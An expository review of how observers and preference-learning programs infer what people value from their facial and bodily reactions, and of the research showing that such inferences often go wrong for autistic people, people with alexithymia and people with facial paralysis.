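# Reading people's values from their reactions in autism, alexithymia and facial paralysis

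## How reactions are used to infer what a person values

Reaction-reading means inferring what someone feels, wants or values from their face, voice, posture or gaze after an event. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a woman unwraps a scarf and smiles, and the friend who gave it to her concludes, without asking, that she wanted a scarf, or at least that she likes this one. He may buy her matching gloves next year because of a smile that lasted about a second.

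Computer programs called preference learners work in a similar way. They estimate what a person wants from evidence that can include the person's reactions, then act on the estimate. Both the friend and the program rely on an assumption about how people look when they get what they want. That assumption is much less reliable for autistic people, people with alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's feelings) and people with facial paralysis, because observers often misjudge how these people show their feelings.

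### From the gift to the smile and back

Psychologists describe the friend as reasoning backwards along a chain of causes. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, set out this chain as ordinary people seem to understand it. It begins with an event (the scarf arrives), what the woman believed beforehand and what she desires. She evaluates the event against those beliefs and desires, which emotion researchers call appraisal, and a feeling results. The feeling then produces a visible reaction, and perhaps an action too, such as putting the scarf on.

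If a woman opens a parcel and finds a scarf that she wanted but didn't expect, she feels happy and surprised, and her face shows both. A friend who sees her reaction infers that she wanted the scarf and didn't know it was coming. The friend has to consider her beliefs as well as her desires, because a muted reaction to a scarf she badly wanted may mean only that she had already looked in the bag.

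Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this backward reasoning into arithmetic:

P(value | reaction, event) ∝ P(reaction | value, event) × P(value)

The friend wants to know the left side, the probability that she values scarves given that she has just received one and smiled. P(value) is the probability he gave to her valuing scarves before she reacted (she is always cold, but she already owns four). P(reaction | value, event) is the probability that someone who values scarves would smile on receiving one, and he needs the same number for someone who doesn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so he multiplies the two terms for each possibility and then rescales the results to add up to one.

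When a woman smiles at a present, how much an observer learns depends on how much more likely she is to smile if she likes it than if she doesn't. If she smiles at every present out of politeness, the two probabilities are equal and he learns nothing from her smile about whether she likes this one. Her smile is much better evidence if she smiles only when she is pleased and the observer knows that about her.

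(The rule in this form also takes it that the event itself carries no news about the value. That is fair enough for a present from someone else. If she had bought the scarf herself, the purchase would be evidence too, and Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, add a separate term for the person's own action in such cases.)

The woman's feeling does not appear in the formula, but it is still there inside P(reaction | value, event). Leaving beliefs aside to keep things short, the version that Ong and colleagues give comes to this:

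P(reaction | value, event) = Σ P(reaction | feeling) × P(feeling | value, event)

The Σ means that the observer adds up the product over every feeling she might have had. One factor, appraisal, is how likely a person with this value is to feel a certain way about this event. The other, display, is how likely a person who feels that way is to look like this. The equation assumes that the event affects the face only through the feeling. This is a simplification, because people who open presents in front of the giver, for example, have reasons to smile that have nothing to do with the contents.

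### A feeling is evidence of a value

An observer who correctly identifies a person's feeling still has to infer what that person values. Feelings are brief and are always about something in particular, but the observer can't tell from the face what that is. For example, a man who winces at a vaccination he booked himself still wants to be vaccinated.

Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, define the connection between feelings and values in formal logic. A person is joyful about an action with respect to some value if and only if she has that value and believes that the valued thing holds now but did not hold before the action. Because the value is part of the definition, the same event can produce opposite feelings. A child is glad to get dessert, for example, while a person with diabetes is distressed by it. However, an observer usually sees the feeling and the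 event but not the value that connects them. In the paper's example, a robot's user drops a cup of coffee and is upset. The robot can conclude only that the user cares about the cup or the coffee, and it has to wait for another accident to learn which. If the user later drops an empty cup and isn't upset, the robot can rule out the cup and infer that the user cares about the coffee.

The second step relies on the absence of a reaction. In the scheme that Luo and colleagues propose, an observer who sees no distress where it would be expected gains an argument that the person does not hold the value. This is sensible when a person's distress reliably shows. When it doesn't, the robot will rule out values that the person does hold, even though every step of its logic is valid.

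### Where the probabilities come from

An expression model is an observer's or program's assumption about how likely each visible reaction is, given what the person feels or wants. Applying Bayes' rule to a reaction requires an expression model, because it supplies the term P(reaction | value, event). A human observer's expression model is a set of habits. A program's may be an explicit table of probabilities, or may be implicit in a classifier trained on labelled pictures of faces.

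In practice the numbers tend to come from typical people, and often from their opinions. Wu and colleagues obtained theirs from raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters learned what a fictional character believed and wanted and how an event had turned out, then looked at a picture of her face and rated its plausibility from 0 to 100. The researchers had made the faces by blending photographs of basic expressions. This was reasonable because they wanted to model how ordinary observers reason. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, state explicitly that their model is a hypothesis about observers' intuitive theory of other minds, not about people's actual emotions, and that they did not set out to test whether the observers were right.

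An engineer who uses such numbers in a preference learner therefore gets popular beliefs about faces rather than a record of how faces move. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) notes that intuitive theories of emotion also differ across cultures and between individuals. Getting the probabilities from a large language model would probably not solve the problem, because its estimates of how a pleased person looks would presumably come from what people usually write about pleased people. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, using a language model to estimate each probability in Bayesian inference about beliefs and goals, but it works from actions and words, not faces.

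Programs that learn from recordings of real faces and voices depend on who was recorded. *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking* (2025) calls for emotion datasets to include more neurodiverse people, arguing that they often express emotions differently. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) cites an earlier warning that hiring software may mistake an autistic candidate's lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence.

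A poor expression model can easily matter more as observations accumulate. Suppose the friend assumes that pleased people smile, but the woman's pleasure rarely shows on her face. Every birthday he then sees another unsmiling reaction and becomes surer that she dislikes his presents.

### Where the inference can go wrong

Inferring what someone values from their reactions can go wrong at the feeling, the display or the measurement. In each case the observer ends up with a wrong belief about what the person values, and the failures look the same from outside.

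*The person may feel differently about the event.* A woman who is very fond of her friends but finds sudden noise unbearable may be distressed by a surprise party and show it in an ordinary way. The guests would read her face correctly, but they would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't care for their company. That conclusion assumes that anyone who liked their company would enjoy the party. In their 2018 review, Ong and colleagues describe two ways an observer can make this kind of mistake. He may attend to features of the event that don't matter to the person, for example by applying his own culture's norms to someone from another culture. Or he may be mistaken about what the person believed and wanted to begin with.

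*The person may show the same feeling differently.* She is as pleased with the scarf as anyone would be, but her face stays still, or she looks away or flaps her hands. Here the observer gets the feeling itself wrong. People differ partly in expressivity, meaning how much of their feeling shows in outward behaviour. But a person can be highly expressive in a form that a particular observer has never learned to read, and expressing the feeling more strongly would not help that observer.

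*The observer or instrument may measure the reaction badly.* A camera may capture only half the face, or face-tracking software may lose the corner of a mouth that moves asymmetrically. A program with a camera but no microphone will miss delight that a person expresses only in her voice. In each case the reaction would have been informative, but the measurement entered into the formula doesn't accurately reflect it.

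Each failure needs a different repair. Better cameras wouldn't help the party guests, who saw everything. A new expression model fitted to the woman with the still face would correct her friend's mistake, but it would be useless if her face were still because she disliked the scarf. This also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because when observers misjudge a group of people, you can't tell from the error rate alone which link failed.

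### Autism, alexithymia and facial paralysis

Autism is a developmental disability that involves difficulties with social interaction or communication, together with restricted interests or repetitive behaviours. It varies widely between people. In *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues searched health and school records at 16 sites in the United States and found that services had identified 32.2 of every 1,000 eight-year-olds as autistic in 2022, or one in 31. The rate ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in California, probably in large part because of differences in who gets assessed. The CDC, the US public health agency that runs the monitoring network, cautions that the figure may not represent all American children. Among the autistic children whose records included information on cognitive ability,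 39.6% also had an intellectual disability. Any of the three breaks in the chain can occur in an autistic person, and a diagnosis alone isn't enough to predict which.

Researchers treat alexithymia as a trait that people have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than as a diagnosis. They usually measure it with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire of 20 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. A total of 61 or more counts as high. In *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019) acknowledge that it is odd to ask people to report on their own difficulty in reporting feelings, but they also cite work in which the questionnaire agreed well with a measure based on skin conductance. The obvious way to check a reading of somebody's face is to ask how they felt, but if the person has alexithymia, their answer may also be uncertain.

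Estimates for the general population are around one in ten or somewhat higher: *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* gives 12%, and Raman, Ringold and colleagues (2023), in *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*, give 10–18% for people with typical development. Among autistic people the share is several times larger. Kinnaird and colleagues pooled the available studies and found 49.93% of autistic participants above the cut-off, against 4.89% of the comparison groups. A larger pooled analysis, *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, has 41.0% of 497 autistic participants against 4.9% of 508 others. (The comparison groups come out well below the general population figures, perhaps because they are small groups of volunteers whom researchers chose to match the autistic participants.)

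Roughly half of autistic people, or slightly fewer, have marked alexithymia, but autistic people make up only a fifth to a quarter of everyone above the cut-off. This calculation assumes that about 3% of people are autistic, and that the rates of alexithymia are 41–50% in autistic people and 4.9% in non-autistic people. The result is rough because it combines a count of American children with mostly adult samples, and the higher estimates of alexithymia in the general population would make the fraction smaller still. A study that compares autistic with non-autistic people without measuring alexithymia may therefore attribute the effects of one condition to the other.

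Facial paralysis is the loss of movement in some or all of the facial muscles. It can begin at any age and affect one or both sides of the face. Moebius syndrome is a rare form, present from birth, in which the nerves that move the face and turn the eyes outward are missing or underdeveloped, usually on both sides. *Exploring the Impact of Genetics in a Large Cohort of Moebius Patients* reports that people with the syndrome usually have normal intelligence and estimates that it occurs in one in 250,000 live births. Clinicians have often quoted figures from one in 50,000 to one in 500,000, but in *The epidemiology of Moebius syndrome in Italy*, Carta, Favilla and colleagues (2021) find no epidemiological basis for that range. They counted 164 patients at Italy's national referral centre, or about 0.3 per 100,000 people.

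Facial paralysis separates feeling from facial expression more clearly than the other two conditions do. A person whose face doesn't move presumably wants much the same things as other people and feels much the same on getting them. Many people with facial paralysis express their feelings through voice, words, gesture and posture instead, which researchers call compensatory expression. These can be impaired too. In the Italian group, 22% had speech problems and 20% had an underdeveloped hand.

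## Guessing what happened to an autistic person from their reaction

An observer who infers a value from a reaction usually knows what the person is reacting to. People also use the same reasoning to work out the event itself. A man who sees a colleague leave the manager's office beaming guesses that she got the promotion. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(event | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | event) × P(event)

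As before, P(reaction | event) depends on both appraisal (how the person would feel about a promotion, for example) and display (how that feeling would show). Experimenters can check guesses about events against a right answer because they caused the events themselves, whereas they can't look up what a stranger feels.

*Can People Guess What Happened to Others from Their Reactions?* (Pillai, Sheppard and Mitchell, 2012) introduced a task in which observers watch a short video of a person's reaction and guess which of four things a researcher had just done to that person. The 35 observers could tell which it was. *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism* (Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues, 2016) used the task to compare reactions from autistic and non-autistic people.

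### Four events and forty reactions

The people on film were 40 males aged 13 to 21, half of them autistic. Each thought he had come to pose facial expressions for a later study, but the camera was already running when he walked in. Before the supposed filming began, the researcher told him a joke, kept him waiting while she sent text messages, told him about several mishaps she'd had that day, or gave him three compliments. Five autistic and five non-autistic participants experienced each event.

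The team cut each recording to about seven seconds and removed the sound, since the participants' words would often have revealed the event. Thirty observers watched the researcher act out all four events, then watched the 40 clips and chose an event for each. Nobody told them that some of the people were autistic, and none guessed.

The doctoral thesis *Retrodictive mentalising abilities of individuals with and without autism spectrum disorder* (Pillai, 2014) reports the same experiment and counts the wrong guesses. Subtracting these from the 150 guesses for each event and group (30 observers times five clips) gives the number of correct ones. An observer choosing at random would be right about 25% of the time.

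| Event | Correct guesses, non-autistic clips | Correct guesses, autistic clips |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 139 (93%) | 130 (87%) |
| Compliments | 83 (55%) | 35 (23%) |
| Mishaps | 80 (53%) | 44 (29%) |
| Joke | 57 (38%) | 64 (43%) |
| All four | 359 of 600 (60%) | 273 of 600 (46%) |

Compliments and mishaps account for nearly all of the gap between the groups. Observers easily recognised waiting in both groups, perhaps because it was the only event in which the researcher ignored the person. The joke was the only event for which the groups did not differ reliably, and observers read both groups rather badly on it. When non-autistic participants heard the joke, observers attributed their reaction to compliments 67 times and to the joke only 57 times.

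### The unbiased hit rate

Raw counts can flatter an observer who overuses one answer. Someone who said "waiting" to all 20 clips in a group would get the five waiting clips right without having read anybody. Sheppard and colleagues therefore scored the observers with Wagner's unbiased hit rate:

unbiased hit rate = hits² / (clips showing the event × times the observer chose the event)

This is the share of the waiting clips that the observer labelled "waiting", multiplied by the share of her "waiting" answers that were right. The observer who always says "waiting" gets 5/5 × 5/20 = 0.25. One who says it five times and is right four times gets 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64, even though she has one fewer hit.

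On this measure the observers did better with non-autistic participants for waiting, mishaps and compliments, and the joke again showed no reliable difference. All eight averages (four events, two groups) were significantly above zero, but guessing also scores above zero. An observer who gives each answer five times at random will average about 0.09, because only an observer with no hits scores zero. Pillai used a different measure, d′, which compares how often observers choose an event when it is right with how often they choose it when it is wrong. Guessing scores zero on d′, and by that standard the observers did no better than guessing when autistic participants had heard about mishaps or received compliments.

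### Differently but not less?

Sheppard and colleagues tested whether the autistic participants' reactions were harder to identify because their faces were less expressive. They asked 20 new observers to rate each person's expressiveness from 1 to 7, without telling them about the events. When each event was analysed separately, these observers rated the autistic participants reliably lower only after compliments. There was no reliable difference after mishaps, even though the first observers had found those autistic clips much harder to match to the event.

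Another 20 observers described each reaction in their own words. A rater counted how often they mentioned internal states (someone seemed "a bit grumpy"), visible behaviour (he raised an eyebrow) or a possible event (somebody had cracked a joke). The observers mentioned internal states somewhat more often for autistic participants, and the other two counts did not differ between groups. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that unclear reactions made the observers speculate more about what the person was thinking or feeling.

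From this they conclude that autistic people's reactions are as expressive as other people's but take an unfamiliar form.

The ratings don't support a claim as strong as "not less". Averaged over the four events, observers rated the autistic participants as less expressive (p = .001). Finding no difference in three events, with five people per group in each, doesn't establish that there was none. The exception, compliments, is awkward for the claim because it also produced the lowest accuracy.

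The evidence that the two groups react differently comes mainly from the mishaps, where they got similar ratings for expressiveness but observers guessed correctly 80 times for one group and 44 times for the other. The free descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem because the rater counted how often observers mentioned feelings, not which feelings they mentioned, so "delighted" and "annoyed" would have counted the same.

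Pillai reports that observers most often mistook autistic participants' reactions to compliments for reactions to the joke. (The thesis's breakdown of errors for the autistic clips doesn't add up to its own totals, so only the broad pattern is usable.) A joke and a compliment are both friendly, so an observer who confuses them may still have judged correctly whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral (its valence). A preference learner that needed only the valence might not be misled. The errors on mishaps look worse, because observers tended to think that a participant who had just heard about the researcher's bad day had been kept waiting or given a compliment.

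Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, describe two reasons an observer may fail to work out what happened from a person's reaction. The person may react in much the same way whatever happens, so the observer can only guess. Or the person may react in a way that suggests the wrong event, for example by frowning at a joke. They propose that accuracy near chance would indicate uniform reactions, and accuracy below chance would indicate misleading ones. This test can fail, since accuracy for compliments was close to chance even though the errors leaned heavily towards one wrong answer. A better test, which they also propose, is to film each person in several situations, whereas each person in the 2016 experiment experienced only one.

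### A different feeling or a different display

The experiment controlled what happened to the participants but not how they felt about it. Suppose compliments from a stranger embarrass an autistic boy more than they please him. He looks embarrassed, and the observers see this correctly, but they guess the wrong event because they expect compliments to please people. They would also guess wrong if he were delighted but showed it in a way they didn't recognise. The error would then come from how he displayed the emotion rather than how he appraised the compliment.

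Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the four events may have produced different mental states in the two groups. They suggest that future studies ask participants how they felt, but note that autistic participants may find this hard to describe. For compliments, there is some reason to suspect that the feeling itself differed. Pillai cites an earlier experiment in which autistic children smiled on finishing a puzzle but tended to turn away when they were praised. This is ambiguous, though, because a child might turn away from praise he enjoys.

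The two explanations call for opposite responses. An observer is right to stop complimenting the boy if he dislikes compliments, but if he likes them, the observer has misread his face and taken away something he enjoys.

Two details in the thesis could also explain part of the gap without any difference in feeling or display. The team chose the part of each event when non-autistic participants reacted most, so the clip could have missed an autistic participant's slower reaction. The autistic participants also all came from the United Kingdom, whereas 15 of the 20 non-autistic participants attended an international school in Malaysia. Since 26 of the 30 observers were Malaysian, they may have had more practice with people like those at the school. It is hard to say how much this matters, because everyone on film was white and most were British.

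The study filmed only five people per group for each event, which means one unusual participant supplies a fifth of a group's data for that event. The original analysis also treated the observers as the sample, so it supports predictions about new observers watching the same 40 people, which are less useful than predictions about new autistic people. When Alkhaldi and colleagues reanalysed the guesses with each filmed person as the unit, the autistic participants were still harder to read (p = .015), but there was no longer good evidence that the gap varied between events (p = .202). The apparent exception for the joke may therefore be due to chance differences among the ten people who heard it.

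Alkhaldi and colleagues also showed the clips to new observers, who rated each person on nine qualities such as likeability and trustworthiness. Leaving out the waiting clips, people whose reactions were harder to match to an event got lower ratings, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.63 in a second experiment, where observers knew which event each person had experienced, as a preference learner usually would. Knowing the event did not help the autistic participants. Observers who didn't know that the people in the waiting clips had been kept waiting rated both groups about equally badly, while those who knew rated the non-autistic participants more favourably than the autistic ones.

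### Moving triangles by hand

Researchers can avoid the problem of not knowing what people feel by telling them what to convey. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out four words (coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising) by moving two cardboard triangles across a table with magnets underneath it. A camera above recorded the triangles, and the researchers edited out everything else. The animations lasted around 30 seconds each and contained no faces, voices or postures.

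Several months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic observers watched 48 of the animations and rated, from 1 to 50, how much each one depicted each of the four words. The score was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three. For example, an observer who rated a coaxing animation 30 for coaxing and 15, 20 and 25 for the other words would score 10.

Non-autistic observers scored about 2.9 points higher on animations by non-autistic people than on those by autistic people, a sizeable gap given that average scores were only around 5 to 7. Autistic observers scored about the same on both. The evidence that this gap differed between the two groups of observers is weak (p = .048).

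This comes closer to isolating display. The makers did not need to feel anything in particular, and they had explained their plans aloud before moving the triangles. In a follow-up, non-autistic people understood the autistic and non-autistic makers' explanations equally well. The autistic makers apparently had equally clear ideas about what to show, but some of that clarity was lost when they turned the ideas into movement. Their movements had more jerk, meaning that acceleration changed more abruptly, although average speed and acceleration did not differ. Edey and colleagues did not show that jerk caused the misreading, and they note that other features of the movement may have contributed.

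Acting out "mocking" with a triangle is very different from being pleased with a present, because the people moving the triangles were communicating on purpose, while the participants in the event-guessing experiment did not know that anyone was filming their reactions. Still, the triangle experiment shows that observers can misread autistic people's movements even when the experimenter has set what the movements are meant to convey.

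### Do autistic observers do better?

In the triangle experiment, autistic and non-autistic observers performed similarly at reading autistic people's animations. If autistic people shared a way of expressing themselves, the autistic observers should have done better. Alkhaldi and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that autistic observers, like non-autistic ones, read non-autistic people's animations better than autistic people's, but it found no reliable difference for autistic observers.

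Edey and colleagues offer two explanations. Autistic people may move differently from one another as well as from non-autistic people, so being autistic is little help in reading another autistic person. There was a hint of this in the data, as jerk varied more across each autistic maker's four animations, but the difference did not reach significance. Alternatively, autistic people may have learned to read both autistic and non-autistic movement because they live among non-autistic people.

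Sheppard and colleagues did not show their 40 clips to autistic observers. Pillai, Sheppard and colleagues tested autistic observers on the same kind of task in *Using other minds as a window onto the world*. The autistic observers identified events less accurately than a comparison group, although both groups spent similar amounts of time looking at the eyes and mouth. The people filmed were not autistic, so the experiment can't show whether autistic observers would read autistic reactions any better.

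People's own impressions give more support to the idea of a shared style. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, and each group believed it read its own members better. This fits the double empathy problem, the thesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. But the survey didn't measure accuracy, and respondents may have been thinking of friends, whom they would know how to read anyway.

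### Checking against what people say they felt

*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) collected narrators' ratings of their own feelings, which the event-guessing experiment lacked. Two autistic and two non-autistic people told stories about times when they had been angry, afraid, happy or sad, plus a neutral story. Each narrator rated how strong the emotion was from moment to moment while telling the story. Eighty-one observers from the general public did the same while watching, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings.

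Observers' ratings matched narrators' own reports of their feelings less closely for autistic narrators when the stories were happy (an average correlation of 0.78, against 0.87 for non-autistic narrators) or sad (0.86 against 0.91). There was no reliable difference for angry, fearful or neutral stories. Observers named the emotion equally well in both groups, presumably because the stories contained many clues. Since observers were judged against what each narrator reported feeling, a different reaction to the event can't easily explain the gap. But there were only two autistic narrators, so the result could reflect how one of them tells stories. The comparison also depends on how well narrators could judge their own feelings, and the researchers did not measure alexithymia.

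*How do we perceive autistic individuals in a non-social context?* (Jaffrani, 2021), a thesis from the same university as the event-guessing studies, found a very different result. Ten autistic and ten non-autistic adults sat alone at a computer and recalled times when they had felt guilty, stressed, in love or proud, while a camera secretly recorded their faces. The groups did not differ in how intense they said the feelings were. Then 156 observers aged 4 to 88 saw all four clips of a person side by side and judged whether the person was thinking of something good or bad in each.

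This time observers read the *autistic* participants more accurately when they recalled love and stress, with no difference for guilt or pride. Another 30 observers rated the autistic participants as more expressive, at 3.9 on a seven-point scale against 3.2. However, observers read the non-autistic participants poorly, and no age group of observers did better than chance with their memories of stress, love or pride. With only ten people per group, a couple of unusually animated faces could also have affected the result. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people's expressions are unreadable in every setting.

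It doesn't identify what made the difference, because so much changed at once. The participants were adults, they were alone, they were reacting to their own memories, and observers had to judge only good or bad. Jaffrani suggests that social anxiety may make some autistic people hard to read in company. If so, the awkward encounter with a researcher in the 2016 experiment would have made the participants anxious, and observers would have seen that anxiety mixed with their reaction to the joke or the compliment.

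The side-by-side clips may also have mattered. Jaffrani's observers could compare a person's face across four moods, so they could notice that one clip looked happier than the rest even if none looked conventionally happy. The observers in the 2016 experiment saw each person once, for seven seconds, and couldn't know how he looked at other times.

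## How autistic faces move and who can read them

An observer's wrong guess about a face doesn't show how the face moved. Other researchers have studied the expressions themselves, by counting and timing them, recording muscle activity or asking raters how natural they look. *Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Trevisan, 2018) pooled 39 such studies, covering 684 autistic people and 674 others.

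### Less often, but not less strongly

Trevisan sorted the results into seven measures and calculated Hedges' g for each, which is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small gap, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. A negative number means the autistic participants scored lower. For reaction time, a positive number means they were slower.

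| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social fit (sharing the expression with others, or suiting the situation) | −1.27 | −1.93 to −0.60 |
| Quality (how natural the expression looks) | −1.03 | −1.33 to −0.73 |
| Accuracy of automatic mimicry | −0.55 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Frequency and duration | −0.38 | −0.70 to −0.07 |
| Accuracy of posed expressions | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.15 |
| Intensity | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.09 |
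| Reaction time | 0.09 | −0.29 to 0.47 |

Autistic people's faces showed feelings less often and for less time, and raters found the expressions odder. The expressions that appeared were about as strong as other people's, and the interval for intensity is narrow enough to rule out more than a small difference. The interval for reaction time is much wider because only 73 autistic people contributed data, so a moderate delay remains possible. The seven-second clips in the event-guessing experiment could therefore have missed some slow reactions.

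Autistic people are somewhat less likely than non-autistic people to smile visibly when pleased, so a missing smile is weaker evidence of displeasure than an observer probably assumes. Their smiles may also look different from what the observer expects.

The largest gap is in social fit, but it is also the least certain because it comes from only 93 autistic people, most of them young children. The two most extreme results come from groups of five and ten. A low score here often means that a child didn't share a feeling with anyone, though the child may still have had it. Trevisan cites one study in which autistic children shared less pleasure with adults than other children did, but showed more while absorbed in an activity of their own.

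The differences were large in studies of autistic people with intellectual disability (−0.73) and small where participants' intellectual ability was in the normal range (−0.20). They decreased as the average age of the autistic group rose. They were larger for unprompted expressions (−0.38) than for those made on request (−0.16). The effects of intellectual disability and prompting are hard to separate, because eight of the ten studies of people with intellectual disability filmed unprompted behaviour during play or other interaction. Trevisan also warns that these comparisons combine quite different kinds of expression. No study included more than six autistic girls or women, so the results describe mostly boys and men.

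### Recording the movements

A rating of "odd" doesn't show which movement looked odd, or whether movement was the reason for the rating. Some studies have found slight differences in the shape of autistic people's faces, such as a broader mouth, and the same smile can look different on a differently shaped face. Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, tried to measure the movement alone.

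The participants were 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. Each person posed anger, happiness and sadness 16 times each in both a cued and a spoken condition, giving 4,896 recordings. In the cued condition, participants moved from a neutral face into the expression at a beep and held it until the next beep, three seconds later. In the spoken condition, they showed the emotion while saying "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist". Participants were told to imagine the emotion as strongly as they could and to reproduce their own genuine expression of it.

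An iPhone's depth camera projected more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face. Apple's software turned the result into scores from 0 to 1 for separate movements, such as raising the left corner of the mouth or lowering the right eyebrow. Keating and colleagues kept 44 of these and left out the eight that concerned gaze. They then used the scores to animate a single computer-generated face, the same one for everybody, and tracked 68 points on it to calculate jerk. Because every participant's movements played out on identical features, the shape of their own face couldn't distort this measurement. (To compare how far each part of the face moved, the researchers used Apple's scores directly, so that comparison relies on the software to tell shape from movement.)

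The autistic participants averaged 62 on the Toronto alexithymia scale and the others 43, so the researchers held alexithymia scores constant when estimating the difference between the groups for each of the 44 movements. With so many comparisons, some differences would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore repeatedly shuffled people between the groups at random, and counted a difference between the actual groups as significant only if it exceeded 95% of those that shuffling produced. Alexithymia also had effects separate from those of autism.

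The groups differed most in how they expressed happiness. At the peak of the cued expression, they differed on 20 of the 44 movements. The autistic participants raised the corners of the mouth less, lifted their cheeks less, narrowed their eyes less and puckered their lips more. The gap was smaller when people were speaking. Averaged over the sentence, only five movements differed, most of them around the eyes and brows, and the smile was weaker only at the start.

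When posing anger, the autistic participants lowered their eyebrows less and used the mouth more, mainly by raising the upper lip. Their sad expressions differed least, although they also tended to raise the upper lip more in these. In the spoken condition, they pulled the corners of the mouth down less at first when posing sadness.

Keating and colleagues had predicted that autistic people's expressions would be jerkier, as their other movements often are. They found this only for cued anger, around the mouth and nose. In cued happiness, the autistic participants' eyebrows moved less jerkily, and in the spoken condition there was no difference. The jerkiness seen when people moved triangles by hand is therefore unlikely to be a general explanation for misread faces.

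The result for happiness matters most for learning what a person likes. Psychologists have long treated movement around the eyes as the mark of a genuine smile, and a smile of the mouth alone as polite. Someone who applies that rule to an autistic woman's smile may decide that she is only being polite about a present she loves. Keating and colleagues point out that such a smile could be genuine, because happiness may involve the muscles around the eyes less in autistic people. But they only predict that observers would make this mistake. They didn't show the recordings to anyone, so they can't say which of these differences, if any, lead people to misread a face.

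### Photographs judged by both groups

Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, tested observers, including autistic ones. They filmed 16 autistic and 17 non-autistic adults posing happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust and anger. Each person posed all six emotions under three conditions: simply when asked, while trying to get the experimenter to guess the emotion, and while watching their own face on a screen. Fifteen of the autistic and 12 of the non-autistic adults agreed to let other participants see their faces. The team took one still from each of these adults' videos, converted it to greyscale and cropped out the hair, producing 486 pictures.

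Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic observers each saw 432 of these for 0.8 seconds apiece and chose one of the six emotions. Nobody told them which posers were autistic. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three posing conditions.

| Emotion | Non-autistic observers, non-autistic faces | Non-autistic observers, autistic faces | Autistic observers, non-autistic faces | Autistic observers, autistic faces |
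|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 85 | 69 | 89 | 75 |
| Sadness | 48 | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| Surprise | 50 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Fear | 38 | 37 | 29 | 30 |
| Disgust | 53 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Anger | 61 | 55 | 34 | 39 |

Overall, observers recognised 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones, a small but statistically significant gap (p = .027). Happiness accounts for practically all of this gap, and when the other five emotions are averaged, the two groups of posers are within about a percentage point of each other. Non-autistic observers were better at reading sadness on autistic faces than on non-autistic ones, and autistic observers did slightly better with autistic faces for sadness, fear, disgust and anger. The gap did not vary significantly between emotions, so this pattern could be due to chance, but it fits the motion-capture results, in which happiness also differed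 most.

Brewer and colleagues used the three conditions to investigate why autistic people's expressions were unclear. If the cause was not appreciating that faces inform others, a reminder to communicate should have helped autistic people more than non-autistic people. If the cause was a poor sense of what their own face was doing, seeing it on a screen should have helped them more. Both the reminder and the screen made expressions easier to read, but about equally in the two groups. The researchers concluded that autistic people have a different mental picture of what each emotion looks like.

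Lampi (2023) found the opposite in *Non-Autistic People Accurately Recognize Autistic People's Emotional Expressions*. In five studies with 1,188 participants, non-autistic people recognised the posed expressions of autistic people better than those of non-autistic people. Lampi, Brewer and colleagues (2023) published the work in a journal as *Non-autistic adults can recognize posed autistic facial expressions*, with two of the researchers behind the 2015 experiment as co-authors. Lampi argues that autistic people could not have posed such recognisable expressions if they pictured emotions differently, and that such a difference therefore can't be why others misunderstand them in conversation.

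The two sets of results may differ because different people posed the expressions. Brewer and colleagues treated the observers as their sample, as did the original analysis of the event-guessing experiment, so a few unclear smiles among 15 autistic people could produce much of the gap. Lampi had far more participants, which makes it hard to argue that autistic people's posed expressions are generally less readable.

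### A shared way of showing feelings, or many individual ones

Brewer and colleagues included autistic observers to learn whether autistic people share an unusual way of showing feelings. As with the triangles, autistic observers should have an advantage in reading autistic people's expressions if that way is shared, but not if it differs from person to person.

The answer also determines what a preference learner would need. A second expression model, fitted to autistic people as a group, would correct most of the mistakes if autistic people share a style of expression, but if each person has their own style, it would describe an average that few of them resemble.

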